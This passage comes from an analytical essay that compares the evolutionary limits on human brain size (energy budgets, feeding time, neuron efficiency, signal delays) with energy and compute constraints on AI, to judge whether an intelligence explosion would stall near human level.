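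He thinks the printing press is evidence against this picture, because it seems to have brought larger gains than writing, which was invented much closer to the threshold. More generally, each advance can happen only once, yet advances have kept coming. He finds it implausible that we have already passed all the large thresholds, since human minds still cannot expand onto new hardware or rewrite their own workings.

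The objection is strongest against estimates of the value of intelligence based on what modern civilisation has achieved. It is weaker against arguments from brain growth, because much of that growth came before there was much culture to accumulate. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that studies of stone tools suggest cumulative culture arose in the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. By then brains were already roughly twice the size of an australopith's.

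### More minds or better minds?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone can learn much from theories about hidden curves of difficulty. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in a debate that began in late 2008. Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a new event from the record of similar past events and ignoring its internal details. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson counts perhaps four times when growth suddenly sped up: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their pattern, Hanson inferred that the next change would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

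Hanson therefore predicts fast growth too, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about its source. Hanson pictured an economy of software copies of human brains, which would grow so fast because companies could copy skilled workers as quickly as they could buy computers. Yudkowsky thought this left out the largest effects. Given a fixed amount of computing power, he expected faster or larger minds to achieve more than additional minds, and better-designed minds to achieve the most. In response to a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible.

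Yudkowsky argues that a large number of thinkers is a poor substitute for better thinkers. As evidence, he cites a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and he accepts that this substantially weakens the example.

The period since brains stopped growing seems to favour Hanson. Two of his four accelerations, farming and industry, happened without any increase in brain size, so larger populations and accumulated knowledge can speed up growth without larger brains. But nobody in that period could employ people with brains three times as large, as Yudkowsky points out, so the record cannot show what such people would have achieved.

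He also objects that the outside view works best when the new case closely resembles the old ones. He compares this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may break down when the policy changes. Growth rates measured while human brains did all the research might likewise fail to hold when machines do it. Hanson replies to this kind of reasoning that inventing new theories about distant events is too easy, and that a theory should first prove useful on familiar ones. Hanson's objection has some force here because the argument rests on a single lineage of apes.

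*Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, questions the growth assumptions, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Brain evolution is at most one counterexample, and it did not involve a search for ideas, and brain growth did eventually stop. Estimating how quickly ideas become harder to find in AI requires evidence about AI research.

### Were humans just lucky?

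Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that producing it cannot be extremely hard. But an observer selection effect could bias this inference, because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how hard it was to produce intelligence would live on one of those planets.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012. According to Yudkowsky's simplified account, their main conclusion concerns the timing of "hard steps", which would usually take longer than the time available. For example, a burglar might have to open two locks in a row, where the first is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 20 hours and the second any time from 0 to 200. Most burglars would need far more than two hours. Among the few who open both in exactly two hours, each lock took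 an hour on average, so their times don't show that the second lock is normally ten times as hard.

If evolution had to pass several hard steps to produce intelligence, observers on planets where it succeeded should find those steps spread fairly evenly over their planet's history. The origin of life or of complex cells could be such a step. The evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Australopithecus* probably was not one, because it took only a few million years. Yudkowsky concludes that this change was probably about as easy as it looks, though his conclusion depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence.

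The selection effect is relevant to the rise in brain size but very little to the halt, because people able to ask these questions would exist whether brains had stopped growing 300,000 years ago or were still growing.

### Could brains have grown as a by-product?

All these arguments assume that selection favoured larger brains because they were useful. But *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which brains evolve to human size without direct selection for brain size.

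Each female in the model divides her energy between her brain, her ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and the rest of her body. Her genes control how she divides it at each age. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning skills, which help her obtain more energy later. Her fertility is proportional to her supply of mature follicles, and her chance of surviving each year is fixed, so selection acts directly only on follicles. Larger brains evolve because, under some conditions, genetic changes that enlarge the brain also lead to more follicles later in life.

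In the model, human-sized brains evolve when females must meet a large share of the challenges of obtaining energy alone and when learning has only weakly diminishing returns, so that an already skilled individual still gains from becoming more skilled. An earlier, 2018 version of the model identified the same two factors. Cooperation leads to smaller brains because individuals can rely on the skills of others, and contests between individuals do not produce stable brains of human size because the energy demands are too high. González-Forero suggests that accumulated culture may be why learning remains worthwhile.

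When evolution reaches its end point in this model, more skill would still increase fitness, but no available genetic change can provide it without losing as much fitness elsewhere. Marginal gains and losses balance for the amount of energy that goes to each tissue, which the genes control, but not for intelligence itself. Brain growth could therefore stop even though more intelligence would still be useful.

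The phrase "no direct selection" can be misleading. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the lack of direct selection follows from the model's assumptions, which fix survival and make fertility depend directly only on follicles. Brains in the model still contribute to fertility indirectly by providing energy, some of which becomes follicles. If intelligence also helped females avoid predators, selection would act on it directly.

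The model also fits the fossils unevenly. It reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, but the researchers chose the mix of challenges for each species to match those sizes. Its Neanderthals reach their final brain size much earlier than real ones did, and the brain of its *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. González-Forero presents the model as showing how human brains could have evolved, not that they did evolve this way. Even a possible explanation is enough to show that a halt in brain growth could have causes other than falling returns to intelligence.

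### Why have we not already evolved to be that way?

We can also ask which obstacles stopped evolution and whether a designer would face them too. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) developed a similar test for drugs and genetic changes meant to improve healthy people. Evolution has had a long time to improve the human body, so anyone who proposes an easy improvement should be able to answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and give three kinds of satisfactory answer.

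The trade-offs of having a larger brain have changed. Evolution shaped people for a life in which food was often scarce and difficult births were often fatal. Where food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections, a brain that is somewhat larger or uses more energy might now be worth having. AI designers are even further from those conditions, since a data centre draws its power from a grid and its size is not limited by childbirth.

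This answer works only if the designer has identified the right trade-off. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of drugs that keep people awake. If sleep only saved energy, well-fed people could safely sleep less, but sleep has other functions that researchers poorly understand. Similarly, abundant electricity will not help much if signal delays or instability, rather than energy, kept brains small.

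A second answer, value discordance, is that fitness and the designer's goals are different standards. Contraception clearly benefits many people even though it reduces their fitness. Greater mathematical ability might be worth having even if it meant having fewer children. For an AI developer, this answer covers every case in which more intelligence was available but did not lead to more descendants, as with the hunter who can already outwit deer.

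Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if greater ability would have reduced fitness, it must have had some harmful effect, and the designer should find out what it was. An AI developer can ignore the effect if it was fewer children, but would want to avoid it if it was a mind that broke down more often.

The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the improvement, even though it would have increased fitness. Some materials were unavailable, so no animal could grow a high-performance silicon chip. Evolution can also get stuck when every small change reduces fitness. The human appendix may be an example. It can become fatally infected, but a slightly smaller one seems to become infected more often, so selection could not gradually remove it. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, point out that an engineer can start from the goal, work out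 all the necessary changes and make them together.

Evolution may also have had too little time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation (one that has an effect only when inherited from both parents) with a fitness advantage of 0.1 per cent takes about 230,000 years to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. That is most of the time since brain growth slowed. Lack of time does not explain the halt in size well, because selection already had plenty of variation to act on. It better explains why evolution has not rewired the brain, which might take several new mutations that are useful only in combination.

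Because of these restrictions, Yudkowsky expects intelligence to be easier to improve by engineering than by evolution. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which is simple for engineers but has evolved only a handful of times, because a half-finished wheel is of little use. If he is right, the effort evolution needed sets an upper limit on how hard each step should be for a competent engineer.

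That limit covers only the steps evolution took, which end at the human brain. Beyond that point, Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level, and he cites psychological evidence that human thinking is far from optimal. Most people, for instance, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having tens of billions of neurons. This is good evidence that better minds are possible, but it does not show how quickly building them would become harder.

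## Does energy limit AI systems as it limits brains?

Energy use is the best-measured burden of a large brain, so it offers the best chance of finding out whether brains stopped growing because extra intelligence became less useful or because it required too many resources. The adult human brain uses 20 per cent of the body's resting energy, an unusually large share, and young children's brains use an even larger share. Luppi, Rosas and colleagues report in *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (2022) that other primates spend 8 to 10 per cent of their energy on their brains and most other mammals only 3 to 5 per cent.

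### Where the brain's energy goes

Even a silent neuron uses energy. Pumps in its membrane keep pushing sodium ions out and potassium ions in, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. When the neuron fires or receives a signal through a synapse, channels in the membrane open and some of the ions flow back, so the pumps use more energy to restore the difference. Cells also use energy to collect and recycle the chemicals that carry signals across synapses.

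*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) lists signalling at synapses as one of the brain's largest uses of energy. Estimates of its share differ. Luppi and colleagues put it at about half of the brain's total. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of a neuron's energy goes on signals involving glutamate, the main chemical neurons use to excite one another, and 13 per cent on maintaining the resting voltage.

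A brain saves little energy by resting. Looking at something raises energy production in an awake person's visual cortex by only 8 to 12 per cent. Even anaesthesia that causes unconsciousness cuts the brain's energy consumption by only about 45 per cent. An animal with a larger brain therefore has to supply it with energy all the time, even when the animal isn't thinking hard.

Some neurons use far more energy than others. The cerebellum, a densely packed region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, holds roughly 80 per cent of human neurons but uses only about 10 per cent of the brain's energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, holds about 20 per cent of the neurons and uses nearly 60 per cent of the energy. On these figures, an average neuron in the cortex uses about 24 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum.

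### What would twice as many neurons cost?

Herculano-Houzel found that energy use per neuron does not rise with brain size across mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. Biologists had long assumed that it did, because they thought larger brains had larger neurons that each needed more energy. For each species, she multiplied the glucose that a gram of brain uses by the mass of the brain, then divided by the number of neurons. Glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40 per cent across the six species, although the human brain has more than 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain. The average was about 6 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) a day for every billion neurons.

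A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, it should need 516 kcal a day, or about 25 watts, a little more than the usual figure of 20. A brain with twice as many neurons would need 1,032 kcal a day. If 516 kcal is a fifth of the energy the body uses, the whole body uses 2,580 kcal a day. Doubling the neurons would raise that to about 3,100 kcal, and the brain would use a third of it.

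A person with a full kitchen could get the extra 516 kcal from about 140 grams of uncooked rice, but a wild ape might not be able to find that much more food. In months when fruit is scarce, female orangutans take in at most about 1,800 kcal a day and lose weight. Herculano-Houzel estimates that their brains have about 30 billion neurons and use 180 kcal a day, so doubling the number of neurons would require another 180 kcal a day when they already eat too little to maintain their weight.

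Each extra billion neurons needs the same number of calories as the last, but natural selection depends on how those calories affect the number of descendants an animal leaves. Six more kilocalories may make no difference to an animal with food to spare but a large difference to one that already spends most of the day eating. Meeting the same energy need can therefore reduce the number of descendants much more with each addition. So a constant energy need doesn't necessarily place brains in world A from the previous section, where growth stopped because each addition brought less benefit.

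### How long can an ape spend eating?

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, tried to find the point at which an animal runs out of time to feed. For 11 species of non-human primate, they used body mass to estimate how much energy each species needs, then divided this by the hours it spends feeding to get its energy intake per hour. Larger species obtained more energy per hour, but only about in proportion to the square root of body mass. Energy needs grow faster than that, so large primates have to eat for longer.

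Their model balances intake against spending:

H × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

Here H is hours of feeding per day, M is body mass in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. The left side is the energy the animal gets from raw food, and the right side is the energy its body and brain need. For a given number of feeding hours, the animal can support the most neurons at a particular body size.

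| Hours of feeding a day | Most neurons affordable | Body mass at that maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

A 70 kg person would obtain about 237 kcal per hour of feeding. The body would need 1,694 kcal a day and the brain 516, which would take 9.3 hours to eat. With twice as many neurons, the same person would have to eat for 11.5 hours. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel take 10 hours as the practical maximum, because gorillas never seem to exceed it. Each extra billion neurons adds only a minute and a half of feeding, so energy does little to limit brain size until feeding time reaches that maximum.

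They calculate that the earliest hominins, with 30 to 40 billion neurons, could have lived on raw food by eating for a little over 7 hours a day. *Homo erectus*, with about 62 billion, would have needed more than 8 hours, which they consider unlikely. They conclude that *Homo erectus* probably escaped the limit by cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and, in their view, raises the energy people get from it.

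The model's predicted feeding times match those of several living apes, but this is weaker support than it seems because Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel had used the same species' feeding times to work out how much energy a primate obtains per hour. The anthropologist Karin Isler objected in National Geographic's *Why don’t apes have bigger brains?* that the argument rests mainly on the gorilla, which needs longer to get the same energy because it eats so many leaves. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, who had already proposed that cooking fuelled brain growth, found the calculations reasonable.

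*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio et al., 2016) rebuilds the model without assuming that the energy obtained per hour depends on body mass. If a 70 kg hominin with 100 billion neurons could obtain 500 kcal an hour, for example by eating more meat and fat, the paper's equation gives about six hours of foraging a day, though the text reports five. The paper also cites the oldest clear evidence of controlled fire, from a site in Israel, which is only about 790,000 years old. By then, *Homo erectus* already had a brain about twice the size of an australopith's.

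They also fed mice raw or cooked beef for four days and found that cooking did not increase the energy the mice got from it. This doesn't rule out a benefit from cooking other foods, such as starchy roots. But the dates make it doubtful that cooking started the growth.

In both models, the brain size an animal can sustain depends on how much energy it can gather per hour. Better tools, hunting or cooking would have raised that limit, which fits Hubbe and Harvati's suggestion that brains grew most when culture gave people access to more food. Energy could therefore have limited hominin brains at every stage without determining their final size.

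### Smaller guts or a larger budget?

An animal that cannot gather more energy could support a larger brain by using less energy on something else. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that human ancestors saved energy by having smaller guts. Guts also use a lot of energy, and they are smaller in humans than in a typical primate of our size. Better food needs less digestion, so a richer diet would have allowed the gut to shrink.

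If the trade-off were general, mammals with relatively large brains should tend to have relatively small guts. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) tested for this pattern in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. The study allowed for body fat, which uses little energy but adds weight, and so can make an animal's organs look misleadingly small for its body. According to Cornélio and colleagues' summary, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, hearts, lungs, kidneys, spleens or livers.

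This is strong evidence against a general rule, but humans could still be an exception. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* describes other energy savings that the researchers proposed, including slower growth and walking on two legs, which takes less energy than climbing or knuckle-walking. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) also concludes that none of the three main explanations of how mammals meet the energy demands of large brains holds in every group.

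Humans also use more energy than other apes. After allowing for body size and physical activity, people burn about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Researchers measured this by giving people and apes water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen and tracking how quickly these left the body.

The extra 400 kcal a day is enough to supply the larger human brain. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons, which use 168 kcal a day at 6 kcal per billion, and the human brain uses about 348 kcal more. Bones suggest that this higher energy use is old. *The aorta in humans and African great apes* reports that humans have a wider aorta (the main artery from the heart) for their body mass than chimpanzees and gorillas, and that it leaves an impression on the spine. Neanderthal spines also have this impression, but great ape spines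 do not.

So hominins increased their energy use over evolutionary time, but an individual has much less freedom to do so. *Human athletic paleobiology* describes a model by the anthropologist Herman Pontzer in which each person's daily energy use stays within a narrow range. When people exercise more, their bodies use less energy on other functions. If this is right, a person born with a larger brain could not fully meet its extra energy needs by eating more, and other parts of the body would get less energy.

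### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparisons between species can hide trade-offs within each species. Families with higher incomes often have both larger houses and more expensive cars, although each has to choose how to divide its money. Similarly, a species with a rich diet might support both a large brain and a large gut. A better test is to enlarge the brain within one species and see what else changes.

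Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues did this with guppies, as described in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*. They began with three groups of 75 breeding pairs. A living guppy's brain can't be weighed, so they let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They compared each brain's weight with the weight expected for a fish of that length. In each group, the offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line, and those of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained one. In later generations, they bred from the 30 most extreme pairs in each direction.

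After only two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9 per cent larger than in the small-brained ones. Large-brained females also did better in a learning test in which the number of symbols on a card showed them where to find food. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and their first broods were about 19 per cent smaller.

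The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the test showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their own interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). A later experiment, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, indicates that the consequences of brain size also depend on sex. Males with larger brains tended to have stronger sexual traits, which could offset some of the disadvantages of a larger brain. The net effect of a larger brain on a wild guppy is therefore harder to calculate than the brood sizes suggest.

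Aiello was wary of applying the result beyond guppies. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she called for similar experiments in mammals such as mice. Still, in one guppy population, selection could enlarge the brain quickly, as Yudkowsky supposed, but the larger brains came with fewer offspring.

### Birds have cheaper neurons

Neurons can use less energy than 6 kcal per billion. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022), von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues measured how much glucose pigeons' brains use, both when the birds were awake and when they were under anaesthetic. They gave the birds a radioactive form of glucose and used a PET scanner to detect where it accumulated. An average pigeon neuron used about a third as much glucose as an average mammalian one.

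If its neurons used as little energy as a pigeon's, a brain with 86 billion neurons would use about 166 kcal a day instead of 516. A brain with 172 billion would use about 330 kcal, still less than a human brain does now. Nobody knows whether bird neurons could use so little energy in a brain that large. A larger brain needs longer connections, and an average pigeon neuron may do less than a human one.

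But animals can behave cleverly with neurons that use little energy. *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022), from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, reports that crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees, although their brains weigh 10 to 20 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Bird neurons use less energy partly because they are smaller and more densely packed. Birds' higher body temperature may also contribute, along with factors that nobody has identified.

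In the six mammals that Herculano-Houzel compared, selection changed the number of neurons a thousandfold but barely changed the energy each one used. Birds have evolved separately from mammals for roughly 300 million years, and their neurons came to use less energy, but mammals had no way to acquire that design. Energy therefore limited the size of the human brain only in combination with the mammalian neuron. Engineers can replace a component that limits an AI system in this way, which evolution was unable to do with the neuron.

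### How much power does AI use?

AI systems also need more energy to do more computation. Chips use energy to perform calculations and move data, and cooling equipment uses more to remove the heat. Chiel and colleagues point out that energy use can rise faster with size in an AI system than in a brain. In a standard artificial neural network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so doubling the units in each layer quadruples the connections to calculate. Each biological neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a brain's energy use rises roughly in line with its number of neurons. AI developers can design sparser networks too, so the increase in energy use also depends on the design.

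Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI put the power capacity of the data centre's computing equipment at 946 megawatts, about as much power as 47 million human brains use at 20 watts each.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Electricity use need not rise as fast, because newer chips do more work with the same energy. Newer chips account for much of the recent growth in the capacity to run AI agents, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026).

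AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a February 2025 research note from Forethought, put the share at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Data centres used 1 to 1.5 per cent, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of that. AI's share has probably risen since, but even a fivefold increase would bring it to 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

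### A budget that revenue can enlarge

An ape has to get its energy from the food it can forage each day. It can store some as fat, but it can't use the extra food that a larger brain might help it find in ten years to feed that brain now. An AI company, by contrast, can spend investors' money on electricity now, and if its systems earn enough, the revenue will pay for a larger supply later.

Hominins had a slower version of this feedback. In González-Forero's model, learned skills bring in more energy, which can support a larger brain. Modern humans use a lot of energy, which suggests that our ancestors did enlarge their energy budget. But inherited changes in brains and bodies had to spread through the population over many generations, while an AI company can sign a contract for more power within months.

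The price of electricity is a fairly minor obstacle. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running the equipment in Colossus 2 at full power for a year would cost about $660 million. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Buying chips and building data centres takes far more capital than electricity, and lenders could stop providing it if AI earned less than they expected.

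Supplying a data centre with electricity can also take longer than buying its chips. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs either a strong grid connection or its own power station, and new transmission lines often take years to plan and build. Local opposition can delay a project further or stop it. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Each of these obstacles can hold the power supply roughly constant for months or years, but none limits it permanently.

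### Would superintelligence need more power than a country has?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy is a much more serious barrier. They conclude that a system significantly more intelligent than humans is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with present kinds of computer. Their estimate multiplies four numbers:

power needed = E × f × G × s

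E is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same amount of computation. G is the number of human brains the system has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass those brains. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

They take f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts, and the computers needed more than 8 hours to reproduce one second of activity. Scaled up to the 100 billion neurons that Stiefel and Coggan assume for a human brain, the power comes to 2.7 gigawatts. They put the resulting gap in efficiency at 900 million, then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than a real brain. This makes f about 27 trillion.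 (Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, not 900 million, but a factor of four hardly affects their conclusion.)

With these numbers, surpassing one human brain threefold would take about 970 trillion watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022. Surpassing all 8 billion human brains together would take 8 billion times as much, or about 2 per cent of the Sun's entire output.

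Nearly all of this comes from f, which measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's biology. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take far more energy than the calculator uses, but adding two numbers doesn't require that simulation. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and accept that a machine need not copy a brain's structure. They also allow that a less detailed imitation might use a thousandth of the energy. But they insist that the machine would have to do as much computation as the brain does, however clever its program.

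Stiefel and Coggan do not show that every molecular process in a neuron contributes computation that a thinking machine would need. Present AI systems write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and the largest data centre has about a millionth of the power that Stiefel and Coggan estimate a machine would need to surpass a single brain. They would reply that success in limited domains is not human intelligence, but that reply has become weaker since 2023 as the range of tasks that AI can do has widened. Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, repeated the estimate in 2026 but acknowledged that the brain's exact efficiency may remain unknown until researchers have a biological unit of computation.

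Davidson and colleagues assume that all the learning in a human lifetime takes about 10^24 calculations (floating-point operations). Spread over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10^15 a second. They estimate that chips in early 2025 could do about 10^13 calculations per joule of energy. At that efficiency, a chip would need about 100 watts to match the brain's rate, only five to eight times what the brain uses.

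If f is that small, a system needs 300 watts to surpass one human brain threefold. Surpassing a million brains by the same factor would take 300 megawatts, about a third of the capacity of Colossus 2. Surpassing all eight billion would take 2.4 trillion watts, twice the generating capacity of the United States, so energy would still seriously limit the most ambitious version of superintelligence. But a system could outperform eight billion people at research without reproducing everything they do.

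The two values of f differ more than a trillionfold, and nobody has measured the true value. The lower value also assumes that AI software gets as much out of each calculation as the brain does, while Davidson and colleagues think the software is still much less efficient at learning. Even so, their figures show that the hard limit proposed by Stiefel and Coggan depends on one disputed assumption about how brains compute.

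### How much room is left?

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits. They measure this improvement in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. For example, if new software does the same work with half the computation, effective compute doubles.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Number of doublings |
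|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10 trillion times | 43 |
| More efficient chips of the present kind | 200 times | 8 |
| Chips near the physical limit for ordinary computing | 3 million times | 22 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 300,000 times | 18 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further billion times | 30 |

The limit for chips has the firmest basis because it comes from Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At ordinary temperatures, a chip can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule. If each calculation erases about ten bits, a chip could do 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, about 3 million times as many as chips did in early 2025. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed this limit, though Stiefel and Coggan doubt that they could work fast enough.

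The estimate for software is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues projected, before GPT-6 existed, that training it would take 10^29 calculations, or 100,000 times as many as a lifetime of human learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore allow a gain of about 100,000 times. They add a further factor of between 10,000 and a trillion because people spend little of their lives studying and brains had to evolve within biological limits. The total ranges from a billion to 100 quadrillion, and the figure in the table is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The estimate depends on the same guess about the brain's computation that makes f so uncertain.

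Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI could perhaps increase its share of electricity a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could then raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. They describe their work as a rough research note, and they set aside obstacles such as regulation and diminishing returns, which could slow progress long before it reached any of these limits.

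Rapid growth would also use up this room quickly, despite its size. If chips stopped becoming more efficient and AI's electricity use grew 2.5-fold a year, the first hundredfold increase would take about five years and the full 300,000-fold increase about fourteen. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) makes a similar calculation for humanity's total energy use, with a ceiling on waste heat at about 22,000 times present energy use. Growth of 1 per cent a year would reach that ceiling in about a thousand years, and growth of 15 per cent would reach it in 67. Warming would become dangerous well before then.

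### The part of the constraint that carries over

Over a period of months, the power available to an AI company's data centres is roughly fixed, like an animal's energy budget. Running more AI systems as researchers leaves less computing power for training the next model, just as a larger brain leaves a guppy less energy for its gut and offspring. A very fast intelligence explosion would have to happen largely within the existing power supply, because nobody could build power stations quickly enough to help.

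But a fixed supply of power does not prevent self-improvement from accelerating. In Ord's model, progress by AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers accelerates if more efficient software adds to the research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. A company can install that software on the machines it already owns, whereas no mammal could replace its neurons with ones that use less energy. The energy needs of brains provide no evidence about whether AI research meets the condition in Ord's model.

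The comparison with brains becomes much weaker over decades. A hominin had to feed its brain from one day's foraging, and selection had barely changed how much energy each neuron used, so energy could plausibly have helped to stop brain growth at about 1,450 cc. AI developers can change both the supply of energy and how much each calculation uses. Energy will affect how fast AI can grow and who can afford to build it, but the history of the brain gives no reason to expect energy limits to stop AI near the human level.

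## Do signal delays limit large brains and large computers?

Even with unlimited food, signals in a larger brain would have further to travel. This would increase conduction delay, the time a signal takes to travel along a nerve fibre. Energy needs make a larger brain harder to support, whereas delay makes each added piece of brain less useful. If delay had stopped brain growth, that would be evidence that the returns to size were falling, as in world A of the earlier example.

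### What happens when a brain doubles in volume?

A pulse travels at about 1 metre per second in a thin, bare axon and at up to about 100 metres per second in the thickest axons coated in myelin, a fatty sheath. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, its length, width and height each grow by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2. An axon 10 centimetres long grows to 12.6 centimetres, and at 6 metres per second its delay rises from 17 to 21 milliseconds.

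Wider axons could make up for the longer distance. A pulse moves forward because current flows ahead of it inside the axon, and a wider axon offers that current less resistance. But in thin axons without myelin, doubling the width doubles the energy used and raises the speed by only about 40 per cent, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of width. An axon that is 26 per cent longer must be about 59 per cent wider to deliver a pulse in the same time, and the added length and width together double the energy used for each pulse.

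The space that axons take up is an even bigger problem. In axons with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so a given increase in speed takes less extra space than in axons without myelin. The table shows what happens for both types when a brain doubles in volume and has twice as many fibres.

| Change when brain volume doubles | Fibres keep their width | Delay stays constant, with myelin | Delay stays constant, without myelin |
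|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a fibre | × 1.26 | × 1.26 | × 1.26 |
| Width of a fibre | × 1 | × 1.26 | × 1.59 |
| Delay | × 1.26 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Volume of one fibre | × 1.26 | × 2 | × 3.2 |
| Volume of all fibres | × 2.5 | × 4 | × 6.3 |

A brain twice as large would need four to six times as much wiring to keep every signal as prompt as before. The extra wiring would push the brain's regions further apart, which would lengthen the fibres again. Scientific American gives the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the left and right halves of the brain. If it grew fast enough to keep both the connections and the delays constant, it would force the halves apart and cancel the benefit.

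*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron microscope study of three human brains and one macaque brain, reports that most axons in the corpus callosum are about as wide in large mammals as in small ones. Large brains compromise by adding a small number of very thick fibres. The widest found was 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across in a human and 6.5 in the macaque. Some human fibres are about 15 centimetres long, and a signal has to travel at 30 metres per second to cover that distance in 5 milliseconds.

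Wang and colleagues (2008), whose results Hofman summarises, found the same pattern across mammals. As brains get larger, their white matter contains fewer thin, slow axons and more thick ones with myelin, which are faster and use less energy per pulse but take up more room. In all the species studied, signals in the fastest fibres cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. A large brain can therefore send some urgent messages quickly, but most of its signals arrive later than they would in a small brain.

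### Why can't every part connect to every other?

Distance would matter less if most signals were local, but a brain is useful partly because distant regions can combine information. If each of n units sends a fibre to every other unit, the brain needs n(n − 1) fibres, or nearly n squared. A thousand units need 999,000 fibres and two thousand need almost 4 million, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the number of fibres. Any increase in fibre length adds further to the wiring.

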